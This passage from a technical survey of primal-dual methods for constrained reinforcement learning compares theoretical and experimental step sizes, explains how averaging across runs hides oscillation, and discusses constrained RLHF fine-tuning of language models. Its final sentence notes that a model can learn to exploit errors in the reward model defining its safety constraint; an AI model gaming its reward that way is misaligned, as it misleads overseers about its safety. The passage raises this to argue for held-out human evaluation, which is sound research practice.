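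The theorems specify how η and τ should shrink with the target accuracy ε, but in these experiments the settings for the regularised methods were chosen by hand or by grid search. The table compares the two sets of settings for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms in the theorems.

| Method | Step size used | Step size from the theorem | Updates run | Updates from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
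| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,060 | 1,000,000 |
| Dual descent with one inner step, Lu and colleagues | 0.0001 to 0.1 in the grid worlds | 0.003 | 950 | 3,200 |
| Off-policy learner, Tran and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 15,000 | 1,000,000 |
| On-policy learner, Tran and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.001 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

For RPG-PD, the theorem sets τ to ε² = 0.01 and η to ε⁴ = 0.0001, so 1/(ητ) is a million. With those settings, 1,060 updates would reduce the distance bound by only about 0.1%. The run by Ding and colleagues converged because its step size was 1,000 times larger.

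The constants widen the difference between theory and experiment, and the methods work far outside the settings that the proofs cover. With γ = 0.9 and utilities between −1 and 1, the RPG-PD theorem allows a step size of at most 0.05, so η = 0.1 is outside its range. For OPG-PD, the limit is 1/8,000 or less, and the fastest run used 0.2. For the off-policy learner, the bound gives about 10^18 episodes for a problem of the test problem's size, again leaving out numerical constants.

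Even a long run at fixed τ cannot reveal the exponent, which describes how the number of steps grows as τ and ε shrink together. Ding and colleagues conjecture that RPG-PD's rate cannot be improved without changing the algorithm, based on a plot in which the distance to the optimal policy levels off. But the curve levels off because of the bias at that τ. Tran and colleagues have since lowered the exponent with a sharper conversion.

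A direct test is to choose several values of ε, tune η and τ separately for each, and record the first step after which every policy is within ε. The slope of the step count against 1/ε on logarithmic axes estimates the exponent for that problem. Using the theorem's settings instead would show how loose the bound is there. An ordinary computer can run a million updates with exact values on a tabular problem with about 20 states.

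### How averages hide oscillation

Researchers often plot the average over several runs with different random seeds, which can hide oscillation in the individual runs. Suppose the constraint violation in each of 30 runs swings between −0.1 and 0.1, and the runs are out of step. Each run violates the constraint by more than 0.05 a third of the time, but the average swings by only about 0.1/√30, or 0.018, so its curve looks almost flat. Tran and colleagues therefore plot single runs.

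A shaded band around the average does not reveal the oscillation. In this example, the standard deviation across runs is about 0.07 at every step, so the band would look the same if each run had settled at its own constant level. A running average over time also hides oscillation, as weak regret does.

Plotting each run's violation separately over the final stretch of training avoids both kinds of averaging. With many runs, a table can give each run's reward gap and its median and largest violation over that stretch. The share of runs whose last policy is infeasible is also useful, because the last policy is the one a user would deploy.

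Experiments should report both the constraint violation and the reward gap with their signs. Ding and colleagues plot the absolute value of the violation in some figures, which makes an over-cautious policy look the same as an unsafe one. Counting only positive violations hides how much slack a policy leaves unused.

### Fine-tuning language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains reward models on human comparisons of answers, then adjusts a language model to score highly. A constrained version maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average safety score above a threshold. It also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, with weight β.

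*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proposes an optimistic method for this problem that, like OPG-PD, predicts the next policy and the next λ before each actual update. The paper proves that the last iterate converges to an optimal solution in the idealised version, where the policy can be any distribution over answers. For neural networks, it proves convergence to a neighbourhood whose size depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent the required policy. Each round takes more computation than in a plain primal-dual method because the policy is optimised twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual update.

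Li and colleagues motivate the method with the outward spiral of gradient steps on a bilinear problem, but that example leaves out the divergence penalty. In the two-action problem with an even mixture as the original policy, multiplicative steps of size η spiral inwards near the solution if the penalty's weight β is above η/4. The penalty is part of the RLHF objective, so the damping it provides doesn't bias the solution. A plain primal-dual method may therefore converge in RLHF when β is large compared with the step size.

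An experiment on language models would need to vary β to separate the effect of optimistic steps from that of the penalty. It should also measure the safety of successive checkpoints with human judgements not used in training, because a model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model that defines its constraint.
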